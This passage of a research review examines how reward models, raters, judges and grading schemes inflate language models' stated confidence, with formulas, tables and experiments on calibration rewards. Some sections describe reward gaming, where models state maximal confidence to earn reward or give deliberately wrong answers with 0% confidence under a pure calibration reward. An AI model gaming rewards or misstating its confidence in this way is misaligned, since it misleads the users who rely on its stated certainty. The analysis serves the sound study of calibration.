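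This supports the view that reward optimisation, rather than fine-tuning, is the cause. However, the starting model had already been through GRPO, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning can repair a model's calibration but does not show how it affects a model that has not been through GRPO. The training data also covered the same seven benchmarks as the test and included practice at judging answers. Fine-tuning on correct answers to exam questions directly rewards calibrated probabilities on such questions. Ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches a model to chat, offers no such practice, so the result does not contradict the 2023 finding that instruction tuning harms calibration.

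### Reasoning models and recent frontier models

Training with verifiable rewards is a useful test of preference collapse because it doesn't use preferences between responses. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports training Qwen3 8B this way with GRPO. The model's average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%, and the standard deviation fell from about 8 percentage points to 3 (a variance of 0.006 to about 0.001). The paper's measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

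Training can therefore inflate confidence without human or machine preferences. A reward for correct answers can be enough, as the calculation with 70% and 100% suggests. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes models trained with this reward as systematically overconfident, and finds that they state the same few confidence values for right and wrong answers. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), this bunching is already present when developers begin training a reasoning model to state its confidence more accurately, and it makes that training harder because the model rarely produces other numbers.

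Post-training does not always leave a model badly calibrated. Xie, Liu and Yao tested GLM-4 9B, a released chat model, and found an ECE between 0.016 and 0.037 on three of their four classification tasks. Its ECE was 0.315 on trivia questions, where it judged its own answers.

There seem to be no published comparisons of calibration before and after preference training for the leading models of late 2026. Companies seldom release the base versions of their best models, so outsiders can usually test only the finished models. The closest substitutes are Dai and Wang's results for earlier models. They found that GPT-5.2 was fairly well calibrated on MMLU and Gemini 3.1 Pro was too often certain.

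A low ECE on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a frontier model is well calibrated, because a model that is right 95% of the time can be overconfident by at most 5 points on average. Testing on harder questions or measuring AUROC would be more informative.

### One format at a time

Studies that isolate one stage of training mostly measure confidence in a single format. Leng and colleagues separated preference training from earlier training, but their models always chose an answer before stating their confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used four measures, but they compared base models only with finished ones, so their results combine the effects of every stage of post-training.

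That leaves the third step of the claim largely untested, because if one format's distortion spread to another, the difference between the formats would change. Suppose that before preference training, a model states 75% confidence on average after choosing an answer and 65% when it judges the same answers without having chosen them. If both figures rise by 15 points, training has made the model more confident in general but has not changed the effect of the format. If the first figure stays at 75% and the second rises to 75%, the inflated confidence has spread from one format to the other. A researcher who measured only the first format would report a large effect of training when both figures rise and no effect when only the second does.

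## What reward models, raters and graders favour

The second step of the claim is that the reward favours inflated confidence. This can happen without developers intending it, because reward models are usually trained without checking whether stated confidence is accurate.

### What the pairwise loss leaves out

Suppose a rater compares two responses to a prompt x, choosing y_c and rejecting y_r. The reward model R gives each response a score, and training minimises

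loss = −log σ(R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the gap between the scores into a predicted probability that the rater chooses y_c. If y_c scores one point higher, this probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

The loss depends only on the two scores and the rater's choice, not on whether an answer is correct or whether answers marked "Confidence: 9" are right nine times in ten. The reward model therefore learns to score misplaced confidence lower only if raters check answers and reject it.

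Suppose a reward model scores "Confidence: 9" half a point higher than "Confidence: 3", whether the answer is right or wrong. If the score keeps rising up to 10, the top of the scale, the model in training gets the most reward by always writing 10, however likely its answer is to be right.

A small preference can have a large effect, even with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the penalty has weight β and writing 9 earns d more reward than writing 3, optimal training multiplies the starting odds of writing 9 instead of 3 by e^(d/β). If d is 0.1 and β is 0.05, this factor is about 7.4, so a model that began by writing the two numbers equally often would write 9 in 88% of the cases where it writes either one.

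It would be better if confidence raised the reward for right answers and lowered it for wrong ones, but such a reward could still ruin calibration. Suppose each point on a scale from 0 to 10 adds 0.1 to the reward for a right answer and subtracts 0.1 for a wrong one. A model that is 60% sure gains an average of 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02 per point, so it maximizes its expected reward by writing 10, while a model that is 40% sure loses 0.02 per point and does best by writing 0. Under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, they would do best by writing 6 and 4.

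### The same response with two confidence scores

Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models favour high confidence. They used RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better response (chosen) and a worse one (rejected). They added an instruction to give a response and then a confidence score from 0 to 10. They then attached random scores to the responses, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low.

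| Condition | What the reward model compared |
|---|---|
| Original | Chosen and rejected responses, without confidence scores |
| Reversed | Chosen response with low confidence, rejected response with high confidence |
| Chosen only | The same chosen response with high and with low confidence |
| Rejected only | The same rejected response with high and with low confidence |

In the original condition, both main models usually preferred the chosen response. In the reversed condition, they preferred the rejected response much more often. When the two responses were identical except for their stated confidence, both models consistently preferred the one with high confidence, even if it was a rejected response. Leng and colleagues found the same bias, to varying degrees, in every other reward model they tested. The bias was weaker when they removed the instruction to state confidence.

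One of the two main models, Tulu 2 7B, was trained with DPO. Such a model's implicit reward for a response is β × log(p_trained/p_start), where p_start and p_trained are the probabilities of the response before and after training. When two responses differ only in the final number, the implicit reward is higher for 9 than for 3 exactly when training has made 9 more likely relative to 3. For Tulu 2, the test therefore measures how training changed stated confidence in this format, which also bears on the third step of the claim.

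The test compared very low scores with high ones, not 8 with 10, so it doesn't show that these reward models would always favour the top of the scale. A rejected response may also be true but less helpful or badly written. A reader who cannot check a response has some reason to mark it down if its writer gives it 2 out of 10.

Every score in the test also followed a response, so the test could not distinguish a preference for large numbers from a preference for responses that express confidence in their own content. A full-range question could separate the two. For example, one response could give a 90% probability that absinthe is a precious stone, and another 10%. A reward model that favours large numbers would prefer the 90%, while one that favours correct claims would prefer the 10%. Without such a comparison, the test cannot show that rewards favour the reports that a particular format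 distorts.

### Hedged answers in newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them close to the best available. They used questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some of the answers. The table shows how much less often each reward model preferred the correct answer to an unhedged wrong answer when the correct answer was hedged.

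| Reward model | Loss of accuracy from hedging | Correlation of preferred label with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 9.4 points | 0.00 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 points | 0.07 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 points | 0.18 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 points | 0.27 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 points | 0.35 |

On school mathematics, Skywork Llama 8B scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. It was at the top of a leading reward model leaderboard, so the problem is not limited to weak models.

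Reward models mostly favoured plain answers even when they could not identify the correct answer, which is when this preference can do harm. On MMLU, Skywork Qwen 8B scored the plain version of a correct answer higher than the hedged version in 99.8% of cases when it could identify that answer, and in 98.7% when it could not. AllenAI's model was an exception on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers. It scored a wrong answer higher when it was hedged than when it was stated plainly in 62.6% of cases.

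The last column of the table comes from a test closer to that of Leng and colleagues. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and recorded which label the reward models scored highest. They then measured whether the models preferred higher labels on questions where the models could pick out the right answer. Three of the five noticeably did. This partly disagrees with Leng and colleagues, who describe a preference for high confidence scores regardless of answer quality.

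Both findings could be true of the same reward model. Suppose it can identify the right answer to half of the questions, and scores "high" above a lower label on 99% of those questions and 85% of the rest. The correlation would be about 0.26, but the reward model would still favour high confidence on most of the questions it could not answer. To settle this, researchers would need to report how often each label scores higher on right answers and on wrong ones.

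### What human raters prefer

*Relying on the Unreliable* reports an earlier test of the same DeBERTa model on questions about capital cities. The average reward was 4.03 for plain statements such as "The answer is", 0.82 for strengthened ones such as "I'm certain it's", and −1.86 for hedges such as "Perhaps it's". Under the loss function, the 5.89-point gap between plain statements and hedges corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a rater would choose the plain statement.

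The raters' preferences were much weaker. In the comparisons used to train this reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and strengtheners in 2.95% and 2.72%. When one text was plain and the other strengthened, raters chose the plain one about 9% more often. They therefore disliked hedges without preferring strengtheners. The test responses were only opening words and named no city, so the size of the rewards may be misleading.

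Preferring plain statements can still encourage overconfidence, because people take them as certain. In the same paper, 25 participants saw the beginning of an AI system's reply and decided whether to rely on its answer or look it up. They relied on nearly 90% of plain and strengthened replies, and looked up the answer for about 90% of hedged ones.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a similar pattern in people's ratings of longer texts. They instructed language models to write cautiously or authoritatively, and had separate groups of people rate the texts' quality, errors and assertiveness. The correlation between assertiveness and quality was 0.68. Raters gave cautious responses the lowest quality ratings and rated authoritative responses only slightly above ordinary ones.

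Hosking and colleagues point out that assertive responses might be better, or that good responses might seem more assertive. The instruction to be cautious also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, which may explain some of the low ratings. The error ratings are stronger evidence of bias, because the researchers also checked a sample of the texts for errors. Raters missed more factual errors in assertive texts. They also reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

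Raters who are given the correct answer seem to be much less affected by tone. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), people who compared answers with a reference were 87.3% accurate on plain and strengthened answers and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones. This suggests that raters use tone as a substitute for checking. If so, giving them a way to check would reduce the bias.

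### Where the preference may come from

Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models generally contain neither requests for confidence scores nor responses that state them. The reward models therefore probably did not learn to favour high scores from questions in the choice-then-confidence format. This is a serious problem for the claim under test, as is the absence of confidence requests from Leng and colleagues' ordinary PPO run.

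Reward models may instead prefer high confidence scores because they have learned to mark down hedges such as "I'm not sure" and treat "Confidence: 2" as another hedge. The preference could also come from pretraining text, which includes many reviews in which 9 out of 10 means that something is good. Researchers could test this second explanation by replacing "Confidence" with an irrelevant label such as "Item number". If responses with a 9 still score higher than those with a 2, the preference is for the number itself.

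Small imbalances in raters' choices can grow during training. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied four reward models trained on the same collection of preferences. In a sample of that collection, raters chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained it. The researchers then rewrote responses to add jargon and had people and the reward models compare the versions. The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs.

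Across five features, including length and vagueness, the average correlation with preference was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test stated confidence, but a similar process could turn a slight dislike of hedges into a large penalty. Hedging and vagueness should not be treated as the same kind of caution, because the reward models favoured vague responses more than people did, and a response can avoid specific claims without admitting any doubt.

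Fein and colleagues found the penalty for hedging fairly easy to remove. They calculated the average difference between a reward model's activations on hedged and plain answers, then removed that component before the model produced its score. The average loss of accuracy from hedging fell from 22.6 points to about zero. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%, so the penalty was evidently not necessary for identifying good responses.

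### Machine judges and the order of responses

Developers also use language models as judges to grade responses and supply preferences for training. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tested five of these judges on answers to factual questions, with a reference answer provided. The table shows how often they accepted correct answers from GPT-4 after the researchers added different expressions of confidence.

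| Judge | Plain | Strengthened | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Most judges, like the DeBERTa reward model, ranked plain answers above strengthened ones, and both above hedged ones. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception. Some hedges were unusually strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which a strict grader might reasonably count as a failure to answer. All five judges are old, and the effect was generally smaller in larger models, so current judges may be less biased.

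The judges also compared pairs of responses, one correct and one incorrect. GPT-4o picked the correct one 93.3% of the time when both were plain and 88.3% when only the correct one was hedged. For Llama 3 8B, the figure fell from 77.0% to 46.8%.

A judge that reads two responses together can also favour whichever comes first or last. The researchers who tested the five judges presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results. This keeps order from distorting the effect of confidence, but the averages don't show whether that effect depends on order. A reward model that scores each response separately cannot favour a response for its position, although Fein and colleagues found that the order of answer options within a question affects such models' scores.

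The order in which a judge sees two responses can make its preference for confidence look stronger than it is, even if order and confidence act independently. Suppose two responses are equally good. Coming first adds 1 to the log-odds that the judge will choose a response, and sounding more confident adds 0.5. The judge chooses the confident response with probability σ(1.5) = 82% when it comes first and σ(−0.5) = 38% when it comes second. The average over both orders is 60%, close to the 62% that confidence alone would produce. But if the confident response always came first, a reward model trained on the judge's choices could learn to add 1.5 to the log-odds for confidence, three times the real effect.

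As with answer options, order matters most when the responses are close in quality. If the confident response were also better by 4 on the log-odds scale, the judge would choose it 99.6% of the time when it came first and 97% when it came second. Order therefore has an especially large effect when the judge compares two copies of an answer with different confidence scores.

No study seems to have directly tested whether order and confidence interact. Such a test would first measure the effect of order alone, using pairs of responses that express the same confidence. In the example, the judge would choose the first of two equally good responses 73% of the time. If order and confidence had independent effects, the rates for pairs that differ in confidence would then be 82% and 38%. Rates that reliably differed from both figures would show an interaction.

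### Grading that pays for a guess

Graders can favour unjustified answers even when they ignore tone. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give one point for a correct result and nothing for an error or an abstention. Under that scoring, even a random guess among k options earns 1/k of a point on average, which is more than abstaining earns.

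A penalty for errors can change this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and an abstention earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is above zero when p is above λ/(1 + λ). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the grader sets this fraction equal to t and solves for the penalty:

λ = t/(1 − t)

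The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. The paper lists 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two thirds. The next table gives the average score for answering a four-option question.

| Chance that the preferred option is right | No penalty | Penalty 1/3 (t = 25%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (pure guess) | 0.25 | 0 | −2 | −6.5 |
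| 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 | −1 | −4 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.20 | −1 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With four options, a threshold below the chance floor of 25% would have no effect on a coherent model. The effect of a penalty also depends on the number of options. With a penalty of 1/3, a random guess scores an average of zero points with four options, 0.33 with two and −0.20 with ten.

Right-or-wrong grading rewards models for answering, but a given answer gets the same score whether the model states 30% confidence or 99%. For this reason, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) classifies a reward for correctness alone as biased towards neither overconfidence nor underconfidence. The incentive to guess can explain why a model answers when it should abstain, but it does not directly explain why the model states 95% confidence.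 It could explain this indirectly if a model that learns to avoid "I don't know" also learns to avoid other signs of doubt.

A single threshold also gives no reason to state confidence accurately, since 76% and 99% lead to the same decision when t is 75%. Using many thresholds does. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) rescales the rule so that a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and answering earns p − t on average. Suppose a model states confidence c, the grader draws t at random between 0 and 1, and the answer counts only if c is above t. The average score is the integral of p − t from 0 to c:

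pc − c²/2 = p²/2 − (c − p)²/2

This is highest when c equals p, so the combined score is a proper scoring rule, and its penalty for misreporting is half that of the Brier score. A benchmark could therefore reward both sensible abstention and accurate stated confidence. According to the paper, however, such an incentive doesn't make a model able to estimate its own chance of being right.

Some evaluations, including AA-Omniscience and FACTS, have begun to count abstentions separately from errors, according to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026). Telling a model the penalty for errors is not enough to make it abstain when it should. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews one study in which leading models abstained more as the penalty rose, though not in the way that would have maximized their scores, and another in which abstention hardly changed. In a third study it cites,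 an explicit instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty.

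## Training experiments that change the reward for confidence

Leng and colleagues found that reward models give higher scores to responses that state high confidence. They tested two ways of correcting this by changing how the reward treats stated confidence.

### Adding confidence questions to the training prompts

They took a version of Llama 3 8B that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, and trained four copies of it with PPO on 20,480 prompts:

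- ordinary PPO, with no requests for confidence in the prompts;
- PPO with confidence questions, where a quarter of the single-turn prompts also asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10 and the reward model stayed the same;
- PPO-M, which used the prompts with confidence questions and a corrected reward model;
- PPO-C, which used those prompts and the original reward model, but adjusted its scores with a formula.

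The table gives ECE, with accuracy in brackets, for answers without step-by-step reasoning. (This is why accuracy on mathematics is so low.)

| Questions | Fine-tuned only | PPO | PPO with confidence questions | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.861 (12.2%) | 0.884 (11.0%) | 0.895 (10.5%) | 0.839 (11.9%) | 0.803 (10.5%) |
| School science | 0.093 (87.3%) | 0.068 (91.1%) | 0.096 (90.4%) | 0.027 (89.8%) | 0.032 (90.6%) |
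| Common sense | 0.208 (71.8%) | 0.173 (76.4%) | 0.222 (77.5%) | 0.121 (77.1%) | 0.046 (77.0%) |
| Common misconceptions | 0.461 (41.1%) | 0.425 (46.5%) | 0.548 (44.1%) | 0.399 (47.0%) | 0.349 (44.6%) |
| Counting objects | 0.505 (48.3%) | 0.508 (49.1%) | 0.497 (50.3%) | 0.479 (50.5%) | 0.441 (50.9%) |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 (48.0%) | 0.408 (50.5%) | 0.495 (50.1%) | 0.385 (50.2%) | 0.332 (48.0%) |
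| Average | 0.426 (51.5%) | 0.411 (54.1%) | 0.459 (53.8%) | 0.375 (54.4%) | 0.334 (53.6%) |

Ordinary PPO lowered ECE on four of the six sets, although Leng and colleagues describe it as making calibration worse. The improvement came from more accurate answers, not lower confidence. Accuracy plus ECE, the upper limit on average confidence, rose from an average of 94.1% to 95.2%. For Mistral 7B, average ECE was 0.396 before ordinary PPO and 0.401 after.

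Adding confidence questions had a much larger effect on Llama. Accuracy plus ECE was at least 98.8% on every set, and AUROC averaged 0.51, so confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On mathematics and counting, ECE equalled the error rate and AUROC was 0.5, as they would be if the model wrote 10 every time. When the models reasoned before answering, the confidence questions raised the limit from 94.2% to 98.7%. They had a small effect on Mistral, raising the limit from 95.8% to 96.5%.

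These experiments are the most direct evidence for the later steps of the claim. Training Llama on prompts in the choice-then-confidence format, with a reward model that gave higher scores to high confidence, raised its stated confidence to the top of the scale. PPO-M used the same prompts with a different reward model and had a lower ECE on all six sets, so the reward was at least partly responsible.

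But the two arms with the original reward model differ in whether the prompts ask for confidence, so comparing them doesn't show whether the form of the question matters. A full-range question might have had the same effect. Leng and colleagues also tested the models only in the choice-then-confidence format, so the result doesn't show whether the overconfidence would spread to other formats.

### What PPO-M and PPO-C reward

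For PPO-M, Leng and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model R on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, y_c and y_r. They attached a random high score h and a random low score l to each response and minimised

loss = −log σ(R(y_c, h) − R(y_c, l)) − log σ(R(y_r, l) − R(y_r, h))

The first term trains the reward model to score a chosen response higher when it comes with high confidence, and the second trains it to score a rejected response higher when it comes with low confidence.

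The chosen response is not necessarily correct, however. If both responses are correct, the loss still rewards low confidence on the rejected one, and if both are wrong, it still rewards high confidence on the chosen one. Each pair has one chosen and one rejected response, so the loss rewards low confidence on half of the responses even if 90% of all responses are correct.

The loss also doesn't train a model to state intermediate confidence. Suppose the reward model can predict only that a response has a 60% chance of being the chosen one. The loss is lowest when high confidence scores log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points more than low confidence. A model that maximises this reward will write a high number even though the gap is modest.

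PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence score from the response, gets the reward r̂ for what remains, and compares this with a running average m of earlier rewards. If s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

r = r̂ + w × (r̂ − m) × (s − 0.5)

where w is 2. After each batch of responses, the new running average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch's average reward.

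Suppose a response earns 1.0 and the running average is 0.6. With a confidence of 0.9, the final reward is 1.0 + 2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.32. With a confidence of 0.1, it is 1.0 + 2 × 0.4 × (−0.4) = 0.68. A confidence of 1 would earn 1.40, the highest possible reward for this response.

The reward is linear in s with slope w × (r̂ − m), so it is always highest at one end of the scale. Full confidence is best for a response with an above-average reward, and zero confidence is best for one with a below-average reward. This holds even when the reward is uncertain. For example, if m is 0.6, a response with a 60% chance of earning 1.0 and a 40% chance of earning 0.2 has an above-average expected reward of 0.68, so the best report is still 1. A fluent wrong answer can also earn an above-average reward, and stating high confidence in it then increases the reward further.

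PPO-M and PPO-C both lowered ECE, mainly by lowering confidence overall. The average upper limit on confidence was 99.7% with the uncorrected reward, 91.9% with PPO-M and 86.9% with PPO-C. AUROC averaged 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.54 with PPO-C, compared with 0.55 for the model before PPO, so the corrected models were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Neither model moved to the extreme confidence levels that would maximise its reward, perhaps because training was short.

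The corrections had little effect on general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, the Llama model scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. It scored 7.81 when trained with confidence questions and the uncorrected reward. Leng and colleagues attribute this lower score to repeating the same instruction in so many prompts.

They also added the two PPO-M terms to the DPO loss, using DPO's implicit reward in place of R. This calibrated version lowered the average ECE of a Mistral 7B model from 0.395 to 0.264 and raised its AUROC from 0.55 to 0.61. But further training with ordinary DPO on the same pairs, without the confidence comparisons, lowered ECE to 0.325. More than half of the improvement in ECE therefore came from additional preference training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that preference training always inflates stated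 confidence.

### Rewards that are highest at the true probability

If a program can check the answers, the reward can depend on correctness instead of preference. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model states an answer and a confidence c, and earns

z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

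p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero when c equals p, so the best report is the true probability, which earns p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the best answer is the one most likely to be correct. Suppose a model gives absinthe a 60% chance of being a liqueur and a 20% chance of being an island. Answering "liqueur, 60%" earns 0.36 on average, and "island, 20%" earns 0.04. Overstating the confidence by answering "liqueur, 95%" earns 0.24.

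Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions, each with several paragraphs of source text. For each question, they removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer it, so the model often had to guess. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
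|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR cost about one point of accuracy on similar questions and none on the other sets. Its replies were longer, averaging 249 tokens against 92, because the model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty. Telling it to skip the analysis cut this to 113 tokens and raised ECE to 0.09. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write the same analysis barely helped, lowering its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. (Prompts can help in other ways: Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, improved abstention in some models by announcing payoffs, without any training.)

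The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the model trained only for correctness did not state its confidence during training. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, all the models gave an answer and a confidence during training, and only the reward differed. Models rewarded only for correctness were generally the most overconfident. With RLCR's reward, Qwen 2.5 3B was well calibrated on mathematics problems.

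### When a calibration reward makes answers worse

A reward for calibration alone can encourage wrong answers. A model that gives an answer certain to be wrong and states 0% confidence has a squared error of zero, which is a perfect score. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, has an expected squared error of 0.24. In the study, Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy fell to almost zero when the reward used squared error or the logarithmic score and did not include correctness.

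Adding a reward for correctness solves this only if the penalty is not too large. If the reward subtracts twice the squared error, an honest answer earns an average of

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

which is negative whenever p is below 50%. On such questions a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero, is better. The table shows Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on questions like those of Damani and colleagues, grouped by difficulty.

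| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the formula suggests. Late in training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence to questions that it could sometimes have answered. The size of the effect is hard to predict. The doubled penalty did no noticeable harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to almost zero on another.

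A reward can be proper and safe from this kind of gaming, yet punish overconfidence more than underconfidence. One in the study gives c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. At a true probability of 80%, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.039, while stating 70% lowers it by 0.019. In theory both this reward and RLCR's lead to perfect calibration, but under this one a model that cannot estimate p exactly should err towards stating too little confidence. The models became less overconfident as the rewards punished overconfidence more heavily. Although this reward is safe from gaming in theory, accuracy on easy problems in the harder mathematics set was 33% with it, compared with 53% when training rewarded only correctness.

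*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer a question first, then trains only how it states its confidence, c, in that answer. The reward is log c if the answer is correct and log(1 − c) if it is wrong, rescaled and clipped to keep it finite. This is a proper scoring rule, and the model cannot raise its reward by answering wrongly on purpose, because the training does not reward the choice of answer.

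On trivia questions, this training lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. It took seven days on one graphics processor. In the same comparison, PPO-M had an ECE of 0.326 and PPO-C had 0.361. Those methods train without checking which answers are correct, so the difference reflects the use of checked answers as well as a proper scoring rule. ECE after training was higher for some other models, such as Qwen 2.5 3B at 0.148.

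### Models that never try a low number

A model can learn from a confidence reward only by writing different numbers and seeing what they earn. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three reasoning models stated less than 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies before training. The strength with which training raises or lowers the use of a number is

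π × (expected reward for that number − average reward)

where π is how often the model already writes it. Suppose a model's answers have a 40% chance of being right, and it states 95% in 98 of every 100 replies and 40% in the other two. The push towards 40% is then 0.02 × 0.296 = 0.006. If the model already used the two numbers equally often, the push would be 0.076, about 13 times as strong.

That paper's remedy is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 50 replies to each question and set each reply's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and 100% if the reply was right, or 0% if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 replies are right, the target is 80% for those replies and 30% for the wrong ones. The fine-tuning used equal numbers of examples for every target value. With this added step, RLCR's ECE for Qwen3 8B fell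 from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects, and accuracy rose by almost 2 points on both. The step required more than 1.8 million sampled replies.

Cacioli found a similar result with supervised fine-tuning alone. When nearly all the training examples had high confidence targets, Gemma 3 4B's AUROC on trivia fell from 0.55 to 0.51. Adding questions that the model usually got wrong, with low targets, raised AUROC to 0.77. The model then stated either 5% or 95% almost every time, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 points. Cacioli preregistered only the first attempt, so the second needs repeating.

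Other groups are building on RLCR. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps RLCR's reward and has the model state its confidence during its reasoning as well as after its answer.

### Whether calibration carries over to other formats

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained their model on trivia questions without answer options, then tested it on multiple-choice questions. On medical exams, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 after training, and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On common-sense questions, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but ECE did not improve (0.282 before and 0.293 after).

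The trained model's accuracy on the common-sense questions was 71.6%, so overconfidence alone could have produced an ECE of at most 0.284. The model must therefore have stated too little confidence in at least some of its answers. It could have learned to do this from training on trivia questions, where a blind guess is almost always wrong. If it learned to state very low confidence when guessing, it would be underconfident on the new questions, which have five options, because one in five blind guesses would be right.

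The number of correct answers per question also matters. On questions with several correct answers, the untrained model's ECE was 0.532. Training on single-answer trivia lowered it to 0.178, and training on the multiple-answer task lowered it to 0.106.

The benefits of RLCR also carried over only partly to other question sets. In Damani and colleagues' table, average ECE was 0.21 on the six other sets, which include multiple-choice questions on common sense and advanced science. That is seven times the ECE on familiar questions. When the model gave several rival answers to one question, its confidence in them added up to about 100% on familiar questions but to more than 100% on the others.

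These tests all changed the questions but not the way of asking for confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 10 throughout, and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* used the same request for a number from 0 to 1 in training and testing. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* comes closest to comparing confidence formats. It trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR on the same questions but with different ways of stating confidence.

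| Confidence format | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high | 0.177 | 0.736 | 0.241 | 0.642 |
| Whole number from 0 to 9 | 0.147 | 0.790 | 0.263 | 0.670 |
| Probability from 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.141 | 0.818 | 0.328 | 0.687 |

The probability format gave the best discrimination on both kinds of question. On other subjects, the three labels had the lowest ECE, but the researchers converted them to 25%, 50% and 75%, so no answer could count as more than 75% confident. At an accuracy of about 44%, a model that always wrote "high" would have an ECE of 0.31, compared with 0.56 for one that always wrote 1.00. The labels may therefore look better calibrated only because of the conversion.

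The experiment shows that the format used in training can affect the result, but it tested each model only in the format it was trained in, and every model gave an answer before stating its confidence. It does not show whether a model trained to state probabilities would also choose sensible labels, or whether training a model to state confidence after a choice affects the confidence it states when there is no choice.

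### The missing experiment

A direct test would start with one fine-tuned model and a random set of two-option questions. The model would answer every question once, and researchers would keep those answers fixed, so that accuracy could not differ between conditions. They would then train copies that differ only in how the prompt asks about the answer:

- the answer appears as the model's own choice, with confidence from 0% to 100%;
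- the answer appears as the model's own choice, with confidence from 50% to 100%;
- the answer appears in a statement to judge, with no choice, from 0% to 100%;
- the model divides 100% between the two options.

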